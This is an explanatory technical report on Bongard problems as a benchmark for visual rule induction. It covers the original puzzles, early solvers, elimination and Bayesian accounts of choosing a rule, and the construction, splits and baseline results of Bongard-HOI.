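# Bongard problems as a test of few-shot visual rule induction in vision-language models

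## What a Bongard problem is

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle made of twelve images in two groups of six. The solver has to find the rule that every image in one group follows and every image in the other breaks. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published the first hundred in 1967 as a challenge for the computer vision systems of the day. Researchers now make the same kind of puzzle from photographs and use it to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

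One example is number 36 of the original hundred, usually written BP #36. Each of its twelve images contains one small circle and one small equilateral triangle, both in outline. The triangle is above the circle in every left-hand image and below it in every right-hand image. The rule must be about this arrangement, because the kinds of shapes, their number, and whether they are solid don't change between images.

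That is the whole solution and the title of the puzzle's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems. The next entry, *BP37 Triangle above circle vs. circle above triangle*, has the same rule, but every image also contains a square that the solver must ignore.

### The original hundred

The problems are in the appendix of Bongard's book on pattern recognition, which came out in Russian in 1967 and in English in 1970, according to the bibliography *References for Bongard Problems and Related Topics*. In the preface, Bongard shared credit with three colleagues, V. V. Maksimov, M. S. Smirnov and M. N. Vaintsvaig. Most Western readers learned of the problems later, through Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

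Bongard wanted to show that the standard pattern-recognition methods of the 1960s fell well short of human vision. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) checked whether this still held. They measured features of the figures in each image, such as position, area and perimeter, and gave them to a decision tree, a classifier that splits examples by a series of thresholds. On BP #2, which contrasts large figures with small ones, the tree split the images by perimeter, which is close to the intended rule. On BP #71, the left-hand images have a figure inside a figure inside a figure, and the right-hand ones don't. The tree separated those groups too, but it used small accidental differences in perimeter and learned nothing about nesting.

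The rules vary a lot. In BP #24, one side has a circle and the other has none. In BP #27, one side has more solid figures than outlined ones and the other has the reverse, so the solver has to count and compare. In BP #100, one side shows the Russian letter А and the other shows Б, in varying fonts. Bongard meant people to work through the problems in order and meet new ideas one at a time, such as the extra square in BP #37.

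Bongard problems are harder for people than the early examples suggest. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) recruited participants online for *Bongard in Wonderland*, showed them problems #2 to #100 in the original order and asked for a rule for each side. The 20 participants in the final data solved an average of about 47 of the 99 problems, and the best five averaged about 63.

### The task stated formally

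In this report, a *problem* is one Bongard item. Its *rule*, which many papers call the concept, is the property that all the positive images have and all the negative images lack. The twelve labelled images are the *support images*. A *query image* is an additional unlabelled image that the solver must mark as following the rule or not.

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, write a task as a set of labelled images:

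$$\mathcal{X} = \{(I_i, y_i) : i = 1, \ldots, n\}, \qquad y_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

A Bongard problem has $n = 12$ labeled images $(I_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is 1 if image $I_i$ follows the hidden rule and 0 if it does not. Six images have each label. The solver needs a function $f$ from images to $\{0, 1\}$ that satisfies $f(I_i) = y_i$ for every $i$ and also gives the right label for query images.

For BP #36, such a function is easy to write down. Let $h_T(I)$ be the height of the triangle in image $I$ and $h_C(I)$ the height of the circle. Then $f(I) = 1$ if $h_T(I) > h_C(I)$, and $f(I) = 0$ otherwise.

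Bongard gave a rule for each side, but in the formal version the negative images have no rule of their own. Bongard's second rule was often more specific than "not the first". In BP #6, for example, the first side has triangles and the second has quadrangles, rather than any shapes other than triangles. For BP #36, the two versions classify images the same way as long as every image contains one triangle and one circle at different heights. An image with two circles and no triangle would fit neither of Bongard's rules, but it would be a negative in the formal version.

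The formula also doesn't specify which function to pick when several agree with all twelve labels. The decision tree's answer to BP #71 was one function that did agree with all twelve. The next section explains how the choice of images rules out some of the candidates.

### From a rule in words to labels on new images

Bongard asked solvers to state the rule in ordinary language. In most modern benchmarks, solvers label query images instead, which is the largest change to the puzzle since 1967.

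Maksimov, a member of Bongard's circle, described in *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (1975) a program that read black-and-white pictures of 45 by 64 points from punched cards. The program chained simple operations, such as filling in a contour, splitting a picture into connected parts or measuring an area. It stopped when it found a rule, which was a chain that produced 1 for every picture in one class and 0 for every picture in the other. Maksimov ran the system on 48 problems, most of them with four pictures per class.

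The program already worked with ones and zeros internally, but Maksimov had little interest in its labels for new pictures. It had no separate test mode, since he reasoned that anyone who could read the rule could predict how the program would label a new picture. He sometimes mixed unlabelled pictures in with the labelled ones, and the rule sorted those too, which is close to how a modern query image works. He cared more about whether a person would choose the same rule, which was far from guaranteed. For one problem with a single labelled picture on each side, the program found 60 rules that separated the two.

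A practical reason for the move to labels is that they are easier to grade than written rules. Someone has to judge whether a sentence states the right rule, and research groups have done this differently. Depeweg and colleagues counted a problem as solved when all three authors found the answer reasonable, while *Bongard in Wonderland* used another AI model, GPT-4o, as the judge. A label on a query image is either right or wrong, so a computer can check thousands of them.

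A single label carries much less information than a stated rule. A solver that guesses will label about half the query images correctly when positives and negatives are equally common, and one that has inferred the wrong rule may still label a given image correctly.

### Early solvers

For decades, programs solved only a minority of the hundred original problems. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) reviews the main attempts. Saito and Nakano's system from the 1990s solved 41, but people had translated every image into logical formulas by hand, so the program did no visual processing.

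Foundalis (2006), in *PHAEACO*, a doctoral dissertation that Hofstadter supervised, also attempted the visual half. The program took raw pixels as input and produced an English phrase for one or both sides. Foundalis meant it as a general model of how people form concepts. Its behaviour varied from run to run, and it reliably solved about ten problems. It solved BP #3 (outlined against solid figures) in all fifty runs, but BP #22 (figures of similar area against figures of very different area) in only three of fifty.

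Depeweg and colleagues got further by defining a small formal language for visual rules and searching through it. Their system works in stages:

1. Standard image processing picks out the separate figures in each image and measures properties such as size, position and number of corners.
2. A grammar lists the ways of combining these into statements. The rule of BP #36 can be written as `LEFT: >(TRIANGLES, CIRCLES, YPOS)`, meaning that on the left all triangles have a greater vertical position than all circles (with height counted upward).
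3. A random search proposes statements and keeps those that are true of all six images on one side and of none on the other.

The search ranks the candidates with Bayes' rule, $P(R \mid E, G) \propto P(E \mid R)\,P(R \mid G)$, where $R$ is a candidate rule, $E$ the twelve images and $G$ the grammar. The first factor is 1 if the rule separates the two sides and the images contain everything the rule mentions, and 0 otherwise. For example, "There are circles or triangles" scores 0 if no image contains a circle, because someone who wanted to convey that rule would have drawn at least one. The second factor, the prior, is larger for shorter rules and for rules that reuse the same parts.

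The language could express a reasonable solution for 39 of the hundred problems, including BP #36, and 35 of these counted as solved. In the other four, the intended rule was among the top five candidates, but a shorter one ranked above it. The result is good within the limits that people set when they chose the vocabulary. It was known in advance that the system would fail on the remaining 61 problems.

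Vision-language models do not need a hand-built vocabulary. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, the best of eight models, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 of the 100 problems. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of problems #2 to #100, as judged by two people. The count rose to 51, slightly above the human average of 47, when the model proposed a dozen rules per problem and a second stage checked them, partly by writing short programs. Much stronger models have come out since, so 51 is better read as a lower bound than as the current state of the art.

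Models' scores on the original Bongard problems may partly reflect memorization, since the solutions have been on the web for years. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for this by swapping the positive and negative sides, and Claude's accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence against memorization because the model was given the correct rule and only had to apply it to held-out images. The test can't show whether the model relies on memorized solutions when it has to find the rule itself.

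### Bongard-LOGO: enough problems to train on

A hundred problems are also far too few to train a neural network. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) solved this in *BONGARD-LOGO* by generating 12,000 new ones by computer. They used LOGO, a programming language in which simple commands move a "turtle" that draws a line behind it. A short program draws each shape using two kinds of command, line and arc. Every command specifies a length, an angle and a stroke style, which can be plain, zigzag, or a row of small circles, squares or triangles.

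The problems come in three types:

- **Free-form shapes (3,600 problems).** The rule is one particular sequence of two to nine strokes. Some negatives differ from the positives by a single stroke, for instance a zigzag in place of a straight line. Such near misses are *hard negatives*: negative images that share part of the rule.
- **Basic shapes (4,000).** The rule is a shape category, or a pair of them, from a list of 627 that people designed. A trapezoid made of zigzags still counts as a trapezoid, so the stroke style that decided the free-form problems is now a distraction.
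- **Abstract shapes (4,400).** The rule is an attribute such as "convex" or "symmetric", or a combination of attributes, from a list of 25.

As in Bongard's set, the meaning of an image depends on the other images in the problem. The same drawing can count as four straight lines in one problem and six in another, depending on whether lines are counted as split where they cross.

Nie and colleagues also asked the solver to label test images, treating each problem as few-shot classification, which means learning a category from a handful of examples. The learning systems of 2020 did much worse than people. The best of them used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones.

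Bongard-LOGO is larger but less varied. It has no rules about the size, orientation or position of shapes, or the distance between them, so BP #36 could not appear in it. Mitchell has a more basic objection to training on thousands of puzzles. She argues that tests of abstraction should need little or no training on the task itself, since they are meant to test the ability to apply existing knowledge to something new, and that machine-generated problem sets may contain regularities a network can exploit without forming the concept.

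That objection applies differently to vision-language models, which have already learned from large amounts of images and text. A researcher can show one the twelve support images without training it on the puzzle. Their training covers everyday images best, so photographs are a natural material for the test. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) lists Bongard-HOI, Bongard-OpenWorld and Bongard-RWR as extensions of the puzzle to real-world images, along with Bongard-RWR+, the successor to Bongard-RWR.

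The first three keep the format of six positive and six negative support images and differ mainly in the kind of rule. Bongard-HOI is large enough to train on. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) used 4,000 Bongard-HOI problems for training and 800 for testing, compared with 500 Bongard-OpenWorld problems for each.

| Benchmark | Kind of rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | A person doing a certain thing with a certain object, such as jumping on a motorcycle | Photographs of people with objects |
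| Bongard-OpenWorld | Free-form descriptions of what a picture shows | Photographs from the web |
| Bongard-RWR | Abstract rules from Bongard's original problems | Photographs in place of the drawings |

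## How six positive and six negative images narrow down a rule

A solver can find the rule of a Bongard problem by elimination. It starts with every rule it can generate, checks each one against the twelve support images, and discards any rule that mislabels even one of them.

Roughly speaking, positive images remove rules that are too narrow, and negative images remove rules that are too broad. For example, a positive image of a blue bicycle removes the rule "a red bicycle", and a negative image with a bicycle in it removes the rule "a bicycle".

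BP #31 shows why a solver needs both sides. Every left-hand image contains one line and every right-hand image contains two. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2025) points out that someone who saw only the left side could also settle on "there is a curve" or "the object is in the centre". More images of single centred curves would fit those rules too, so only the right-hand images can rule them out.

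Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, give a compact notation for elimination, in a study of a similar task with only one positive image. Let $\mathcal{V}(I)$ be the set of attributes visible in image $I$, such as a surfboard or the act of holding. A candidate rule $h$ is a set of attributes, and an image follows the rule if it has all of them. With six positives instead of one, the surviving rules are

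$$\mathcal{H} = \{h \neq \emptyset : h \subseteq \mathcal{V}(I_i^+) \text{ for all } i, \;\; h \nsubseteq \mathcal{V}(I_j^-) \text{ for all } j\}$$

where $I_i^+$ are the positive images and $I_j^-$ the negative ones.

Suppose the six positive images have exactly three attributes in common: a surfboard, the sea, and someone holding something. That allows seven candidate rules, one for each attribute or combination of attributes. A negative image with a surfboard and the sea, but nobody holding anything, eliminates three of them: "surfboard", "sea", and "surfboard and sea". The remaining four all include holding, and two of them also include the surfboard, so it can still be part of the rule.

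The notation covers only rules of the form "has all of these attributes". It can express the rule of BP #36 if "triangle above circle" counts as an attribute, but not if the attributes are just "triangle" and "circle".

### How much twelve labels rule out

Most candidate rules involve properties unrelated to the real rule. Suppose each image has some irrelevant property with probability 1/2, independently of the other images. The probability that all six positives have the property is $(1/2)^6 = 1/64$. The probability that all six positives have it and none of the six negatives do, so that it fits all twelve labels, is $(1/2)^{12} = 1/4096$.

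If a solver considers 10,000 properties, each of which an image has independently with probability 1/2, on average about 156 will be present in all six positives, and about 2.4 of those will also be absent from all six negatives. A probability of 1/2 is the worst case, because the chance that a property with probability $p$ fits all twelve images is $p^6(1-p)^6$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. A property that nine images in ten have will be present in all six positives 53% of the time, but the chance that it fits all twelve images is only about 1 in 1.9 million.

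These numbers cover only rules about a single property. The same 10,000 properties form about 50 million pairs. The probability that both properties in a pair appear in all six positives is 1/4096, and the probability that every negative lacks at least one of them is $(3/4)^6 \approx 0.18$. So about 2,200 two-property rules fit all twelve labels by chance.

Wüst and colleagues give an example of an accidental combination in their work on vision-language programs. The images were ten positive and ten negative computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, and the intended rule was "small metal cube and small metal sphere". One model's program instead tested whether exactly one of two conditions was true: the scene contained a red object, or it contained no gold metallic cylinder. This program classified nineteen of the twenty images correctly.

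The arithmetic also assumes independence, which fails badly in photographs. If the rule is "a person carrying a surfboard", the sea will appear more often in the positive photographs, because people mostly carry surfboards near it. Suppose, for illustration, that the sea appears in 90% of the positive photographs and 20% of the negative ones. The rule "contains the sea" then fits all twelve labels with probability $0.9^6 \times 0.8^6 \approx 0.14$, or about one in seven. Sand, swimwear and a flat horizon tend to appear with the sea, so if a rule based on one of these features fits all twelve labels, several others probably do too.

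Bongard could avoid most unintended rules because he drew his own images. In BP #71, which is about figures nested inside figures, he deliberately varied the shapes and the number of objects. Depeweg and colleagues interpret this variation as a way to rule out more specific rules. Someone who builds a problem from photographs is limited to what people have photographed.

### "Carry surfboard" with three sets of negatives

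"Carry surfboard" is a rule from Bongard-HOI, a benchmark about interactions between people and objects. The same six positive images could be paired with three different sets of negatives.

If the negatives are random photographs, they might show a kitchen, a parked car, a dog in a park and a couple on a street. These rule out "a person" and "outdoors" but not "a surfboard" or "the sea", so a solver could succeed by recognizing surfboards, without looking at what anyone is doing.

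Suppose the negative images show surfboards that nobody is carrying. People are riding waves or standing next to a board stuck in the sand. These images rule out "a surfboard", "the sea" and "a person with a surfboard". "Holding something" remains possible, as long as nobody in these images has anything in their hands.

Negative images of people carrying other objects, such as umbrellas, suitcases and skis, eliminate "holding something" as the rule. But the rule could again be "a surfboard", or "the sea" if these photographs were taken in streets and airports.

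| Candidate rule | Random photographs | Surfboards nobody is carrying | People carrying other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outdoors | out | out | out |
| The sea | stays | out | stays |
| A surfboard | stays | out | stays |
| Holding something | may stay | stays | out |
| Carrying a surfboard | stays | stays | stays |

None of the three sets isolates the right rule. A mix of negative images, some showing surfboards that nobody is carrying and others showing people carrying other objects, works much better, because a rule is eliminated if it mislabels even one image. Even then, "carrying something by the sea" still fits every image unless one of the negatives shows someone carrying an umbrella on a beach.

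If the rule is "carrying a surfboard", images of surfboards that aren't being carried and images of other objects being carried are both hard negatives, because they share part of the rule. *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses negatives that show the same object with a different action, so a model can't solve the problem by recognizing the object alone.

Some evidence suggests that close contrasts help people too. Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023), in *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, made Bongard problems about physical scenes, where the solver has to imagine what would happen next, such as whether an object is stable. People learned the rule more easily when similar scenes from opposite sides were next to each other. Putting similar scenes from the same side together made learning harder. The elimination account predicts this. If two nearly identical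 images have different labels, only a few differences could explain the labels. Two nearly identical positives share many incidental properties, so they rule out few candidate rules.

Wüst and colleagues got the "holding" rule in practice when they searched for small programs that fit the labels on this problem. One run returned a program that checks only whether someone is holding something, with no mention of a surfboard, and it labelled every support image correctly. A run with a smaller model returned "holding or walking".

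These results came from runs with 12 and 20 support images. With 100, the programs did include the object but still didn't quite match the official rule. One accepted anyone holding a surfboard or standing with one, and the other accepted anyone holding a surfboard or walking with one. Wüst and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to ambiguous rules and a shortage of hard negatives. This problem had hard negatives with surfboards in them but also needed some that showed people holding other things. Without those, the rule "holding" was consistent with all twelve images.

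### Choosing among the rules that survive

Once every remaining rule fits all twelve labels, the labels can't narrow the choice any further. As Weitnauer and colleagues note, citing 1980 work by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, the learner has to add some constraint of its own. The obvious one is a preference for simple rules.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, turned this preference into a probability model. Depeweg and colleagues later took from it the prior for their Bongard solver, which favours short rules. The original model is more forgiving than strict elimination:

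$$P(F \mid E) \propto P(F)\, e^{-b\,Q(F)}$$

Here $F$ is a candidate rule, $E$ is the set of labelled examples, and $Q(F)$ is the number of examples that $F$ gets wrong. The parameter $b$ sets the penalty for each error. When $b$ is very large, the model comes close to strict elimination, in which one error rules out a candidate. A smaller $b$ is useful when labels are unreliable, because a single mislabelled photograph would otherwise eliminate the correct rule.

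One example has nine objects, five positive and four negative, each with four yes/no features. The rule "feature 1 is absent" classifies seven of the nine correctly. The longer rule "features 1 and 3 are both absent, or features 2 and 4 are both absent" classifies all nine correctly, but its prior probability is tens of thousands of times lower.

At $b = 1$, the short rule and a rule about feature 3 tie for the highest probability, at 0.23 each. At $b = 6$, the long rule is the most probable, but at only 0.06. The remaining probability is spread over many other rules.

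The model's predictions agreed well with people's judgments in several category-learning experiments. Because a person chose the intended rule in a Bongard problem, a solver whose preferences resemble people's is more likely to find it.

But the vocabulary determines which rules count as simple, and so how well a preference for simple rules works. The language of Depeweg and colleagues has a word for "solid" and a numerical measure of a figure's darkness. "Solid triangles" and "triangles with a high darkness value" pick out the same figures, but the first is shorter and so more probable. Without the word "solid", the same rule would be longer and rank lower.

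Besides simplicity, the solver can consider why Bongard chose these images. Depeweg and colleagues argue that a Bongard problem is a communication problem, in which Bongard chose the images to convey a rule and the solver has to work out which rule he meant. In BP #21, every left-hand image contains a small figure and the right-hand images have none. One of the left-hand images contains only small figures. Without it, the solver might have thought that large figures also had to be present, or that the rule was about variation in size.

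Someone who guesses at the designer's intention can end up favouring a more specific rule than the labels require. For BP #41, Bongard's answer for the left side is "outline circles on a straight line". All the figures in the problem are circles, so "outline figures on a straight line" also fits. Depeweg and colleagues' program gave both rules the same probability because they are equally long in its language. A person might still lean towards circles, since it would be a little odd for the designer to draw only circles if any figure would do.

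Sometimes the official answer has no clear advantage over another rule. In BP #27, Bongard's answer is that the right-hand images have more outlined figures than solid ones. Depeweg and colleagues' program ranked "more outlined figures than circles" higher, and they concede that one could call this rule equally valid.

Considering why the designer chose each image is less useful when the images are photographs. Bongard placed every image for a purpose, but Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random from a pool of suitable ones, so there may be no reason why a problem includes one particular photograph rather than another.

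### Where the candidates come from

So far, the solver has chosen from a ready-made list of attributes. *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* (Linhares, 2000) argues that no such list can exist, because the right description of an image depends on the other images in the problem.

A triangle is the standard example of a shape that the solver has to see differently in different problems. In BP #6 the solver has to see it as one object, and in BP #85 and BP #91 as three line segments that meet. In BP #97 the solver has to see a group of circles as a triangle.

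According to Linhares, a program that describes each image separately computes $P(X)$, a description of the arrangement $X$, but solving a Bongard problem requires $P(X, S)$, where $S$ is the context in which $X$ appears. Linhares concludes that a solver has to describe the images and look for the rule together, with each step affecting the other, rather than describe all the images first.

A solver could give every image many descriptions, such as "one triangle" and "three lines", and eliminate those that don't separate the positive images from the negative ones. Linhares argues that the list would never be complete, since one can always invent another category, and some of Bongard's shapes have no ready name. This is a good argument against any fixed list, but a weaker one against a solver that can go back to the images and describe them again once it has a tentative rule. Linhares's own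 account seems to call for such a solver.

People seem to keep forming new descriptions while they search for a rule. Weitnauer and colleagues, who describe this process, compare it with John Snow's work on cholera in London in 1854. The sick differed from the healthy in that they used water from one particular pump, and nobody had thought to describe Londoners by that feature before.

What people notice also depends on their experience. BP #64 contains ovals, crosses and small circles, and most people find it difficult. Linhares suggests that a sonar operator used to seeing these shapes as submarines, mines and whales would solve it at once, because the submarines head for the mines on one side and for the whales on the other.

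Photographs make the problem worse because there are so many ways to describe one. Someone captioning a surfboard picture without seeing the other eleven images may well write "a man on a beach" and leave out what he is doing with his hands.

### What a correct label can show

Bongard problems are useful as a test mainly because which features matter depends on context. The solver has to work out the relevant features from twelve images, and these features change from problem to problem. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed set of categories from many examples, and the features that matter stay the same.

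The format also tests whether a solver uses counter-evidence. "Surfboard" is a natural first guess from the positives, but a good solver drops it after seeing the negatives. The solver isn't given a name for the category, so it has to work out that carrying is what matters and can't just match each photograph against the word "carrying".

A solver may label a query image correctly without working out the rule, by picking the group of images that looks more similar to the query. Ogata and colleagues tried this with standard image encoders on their synthetic problems and got about 61% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives), where guessing gives 50%.

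A solver can even use context without stating a rule. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (2023) describes a parameter-free technique called support-set standardization. It rescales each image's features relative to the problem's support images, so a feature that has the same value in all of them drops out. With this addition, standard few-shot classifiers scored substantially higher than earlier work had reported. The step resembles elimination because it discards what both sides share, but the classifier never produces a rule that a person could read.

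A solver can use rules and still give answers that look like similarity judgments. The model of Goodman and colleagues calculates the probability that a new object is positive by averaging the predictions of all the candidate rules, weighted by how probable each rule is. An object scores higher when it satisfies more of the plausible rules, so the score looks like a measure of resemblance. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, goes further and treats rules and similarity as special cases of the same Bayesian method.

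Ogata and colleagues point out that a solver can also label a query without settling on one rule, as long as every rule that still fits the support images gives the same label. In Bongard-HOI, the query images come from the same pools as the support images. Every query for "carry surfboard" therefore has a surfboard in it, and the rule "holding" will usually give the right label. A photograph of someone carrying an umbrella would distinguish the two rules, but the benchmark doesn't include one among the queries for this concept.

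## Bongard-HOI: rules about what people do with objects

Every rule in Bongard-HOI is about a person doing something with an object, such as riding a bicycle or washing a dog. HOI stands for human-object interaction.

Jiang and colleagues tried other kinds of rules before settling on actions. Labels for bird parts and facial features took too much expertise to check or contained too many errors. The researchers also looked at scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture along with their attributes and relations, but one photograph could illustrate too many rules at once.

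### Building the problems

The photographs and original labels come from HAKE, the Human Activity Knowledge Engine, which merges several older datasets. *HAKE* (2019) describes over 104,000 images with boxes around people and objects, and more than 733,000 labelled actions. The labels cover 80 kinds of object and 117 actions. Many combinations make no sense, so there are only 600 action-object pairs.

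Jiang and colleagues write a rule as $\langle s, a, o \rangle$, for subject, action and object. The subject is always a person, so only the action and the object vary. They built the problems in four steps:

1. They picked a pair, such as "wash dog", and collected images with that label as positives.
2. They collected negatives with the same object and a different action, such as people walking or feeding dogs.
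3. They cropped each photograph to one person and one object, since a single picture can show several interactions.
4. They drew images at random from the two pools, and rejected a new problem if it shared too many images with an earlier one. The threshold was three shared images for training problems and two for test problems.

Bongard-HOI has 242 rules and about 53,000 problems, or roughly 220 per rule. Each problem has seven positive and seven negative images. Six of each usually serve as support images and the remaining two as queries, according to *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

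Labels depend on context here too. One photograph, for example, is a negative query for "drink with cup" but a positive one for "hold but not drink with cup".

### Repairing the labels

A negative image is only valid if the rule's action is really missing from it. HAKE's labels don't guarantee this, because annotators didn't list every action in every image. Jiang and colleagues therefore revised the labels with the help of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

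- They merged actions that look the same in a photograph, such as scratching a cat and petting it.
- Someone eating a carrot is usually also holding it, so they kept only "eat carrot". In an early trial, they had used such images as positives for "hold carrot", which confused people.
- Annotators sometimes labelled what was about to happen. For bananas, the revised labels separate eating one, holding one and being about to eat it, and holding one with no sign of eating.
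- They discarded images in which the person or object was hard to see, and corrected or removed labels that were simply wrong.

Each cropped image got one label for its most obvious action. Three workers then tried every test problem, and Jiang and colleagues discarded the problems, about 2.5% of the total, in which all three mislabelled the query.

This check was lenient because one correct answer was enough to keep a problem. Even if a problem was so ambiguous that all three workers guessed, at least one would match the official label 87.5% of the time.

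In *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas found that many wrong labels remained in the training and validation sets. They checked the query images by hand and built a cleaner training set of 2,196 problems, with at most 100 per rule. One of their models scored 72.5% after training on this set and 72.1% after training on the full set of about 23,000, so errors in the training labels seem to matter little. Errors in the test labels matter more, because they cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Raghuraman and colleagues found some of those too, but left the test set unchanged so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones.

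### Four test splits

The training set covers 118 rules. The test set covers 166, in four splits based on whether the action and the object each appeared in the training set.

- **Seen action, seen object.** The model has practised with both and only has to cope with new images.
- **Seen action, unseen object.** The model has to carry a familiar action over to a new object. If it has learned "sit on bed", it should manage "sit on bench".
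- **Unseen action, seen object.** The object is familiar, but the model has never practised with the action. "Turn motorcycle" and "read laptop" are examples.
- **Unseen action, unseen object.** An example is "shear sheep". Training can help here only by making the model better at learning from twelve images in general.

Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting all four scores along with their average.

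"Unseen" only means absent from Bongard-HOI's own training set. A vision-language model has almost certainly been trained on web pictures of sheep shearing, for example, so the splits are much less informative for such models. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* reports that fine-tuned vision-language models stayed accurate on unseen actions and objects, and interprets this as real conceptual understanding, but earlier exposure to the same concepts would explain the result equally well.

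### The first results

The models Jiang and colleagues tested in 2022 did badly. Two networks that took all the support images and the query at once and output a label directly scored just under 50%, no better than guessing.

Meta-learning methods did slightly better. The best, Meta-Baseline, reached 55.8% when an automatic detector marked the objects in each image and 58.3% with the dataset's own human-made boxes, so finding the people and objects was only a small part of the difficulty.

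Jiang and colleagues also tested HOITrans, a detector that names interactions directly. They called it an oracle because its training had covered all the actions and objects in the benchmark, including those held out for the test. It solved a problem by elimination:

1. It listed every interaction it detected in the positive images.
2. It removed any that it also detected in a negative image.
3. It took the most common remaining interaction as the rule, and labelled a query positive if it detected that interaction there.

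This procedure is sensible, but HOITrans averaged only 62.5%. In one problem about eating cake, it mistook eating for holding in the query image and gave the wrong label. Strict elimination also means that a single false detection of the rule's action in a negative image eliminates the correct rule. If the detector makes this error in one negative image out of ten, the chance of at least one error across six negatives is $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$.

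| Test split | Rules | Problems | Meta-Baseline | HOITrans | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen action, seen object | 102 | 4,476 | 56.5% | 59.5% | 87.2% |
| Seen action, unseen object | 27 | 4,562 | 56.0% | 64.4% | 90.0% |
| Unseen action, seen object | 21 | 3,291 | 55.6% | 63.1% | 93.6% |
| Unseen action, unseen object | 16 | 1,612 | 55.2% | 62.9% | 94.9% |
| All four (scores averaged) | 166 | 13,941 | 55.8% | 62.5% | 91.4% |

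Jiang and colleagues point out that most models did worse on unseen actions and objects. Meta-Baseline dropped only 1.2 points, which is hard to interpret because the splits also differ in difficulty for other reasons. HOITrans had trained on all the actions and objects and still did worst on the "seen" split. People also scored lowest there, although Jiang and colleagues don't consider the human differences significant. The split that sounds hardest has only 16 rules, so a few unusually easy ones could raise its score noticeably.

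The human scores come from the Mechanical Turk workers who checked the test problems. Jiang and colleagues used small pilot studies to choose 35 reliable workers, all from the US or Germany and with good records on the site. The workers could look at a few example problems with the rules written out, but in the real problems nobody told them the rule or which object to look at. Each job contained two problems and paid 15 cents, plus a 15-cent bonus for consistently good work. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this came to about $30 an hour.

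The human average of 91.4% is slightly too high because it leaves out the problems that all three workers got wrong. Counting those as errors would lower it to about 89%, which is still far above any model from 2022.

### What simple classifiers can do

Raghuraman and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple methods could beat all of these models. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, to turn each photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers, or features. Their simplest classifier averages the features of the six positive images and those of the six negatives separately, then gives the query the label of whichever average is closer to its own features. It scored 68.9% without training on Bongard-HOI.

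They then added the support-set standardization described earlier:

$$f_i' = \frac{f_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the twelve support images. The query goes through the same rescaling but doesn't affect $\mu$ or $\sigma$.

A made-up example with two features shows why this helps. Suppose the rule is "read laptop". One feature responds to laptops and is about 10 in every image. The other responds to where the person is looking, and averages 0.6 in the positives and 0.4 in the negatives. The average vectors for the positives and negatives are $(10, 0.6)$ and $(10, 0.4)$, which point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Subtracting the overall mean, $(10, 0.5)$, leaves $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$, which point in opposite directions. Dividing by $\sigma$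 then puts the features on a common scale, so that those with large values don't dominate.

Standardization improved all three of the simple classifiers:

| Classifier | Without standardization | With standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Closest average | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| Support vector machine (a separating boundary between the two sides) | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (a vote among the most similar support images) | 63.4% | 69.4% |

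Only part of the gain comes from context. When Raghuraman and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set instead of those of the problem's own images, the closest-average classifier still rose to 70.1%, about half of the improvement. The support vector machine did slightly better with the training-set statistics, at 71.2%. Using the problem's own images made a large difference only for nearest neighbours, at 3.5 points.

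Their best system reached 76.4% accuracy. It combined a fine-tuned version of CLIP with a small network that learned to predict a good boundary from the support images.

These results suggest that the models of 2022 failed largely because of poor image features. One of those models, ProtoNet, also compares a query with the average of each side. After training on Bongard-HOI with human-made boxes, it scored 58.3%, about ten points less than the same method scored with CLIP and no training.

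The closest-average classifier never forms a rule, so a model that scores 70% on Bongard-HOI may not have formed one either. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* found that this kind of classifier scores about 63–74% using vision-language models' own image features. The low 70s are therefore a better baseline than 50% for judging whether a model has inferred a rule. Humans score about 20 points higher than that, so comparing averages is far from enough to solve the benchmark.

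### Limits of the benchmark

In some problems, a model can classify many of the images by their background. *Few-Shot Learning from Augmented Label-Uncertain Queries in Bongard-HOI* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2023) gives an example in which the rule is riding a surfboard. The positives show blue ocean, and most of the negatives show a beach. The query is a negative because the person is jumping on the surfboard, not riding it, but the background is ocean and all three existing methods in the comparison labelled it positive. To discourage this shortcut, Lei, Wang and Tan used an image generator to make extra training queries that combined the action from the positives with the background from the negatives, or the reverse. The model trained with these queries scored 68.7%.

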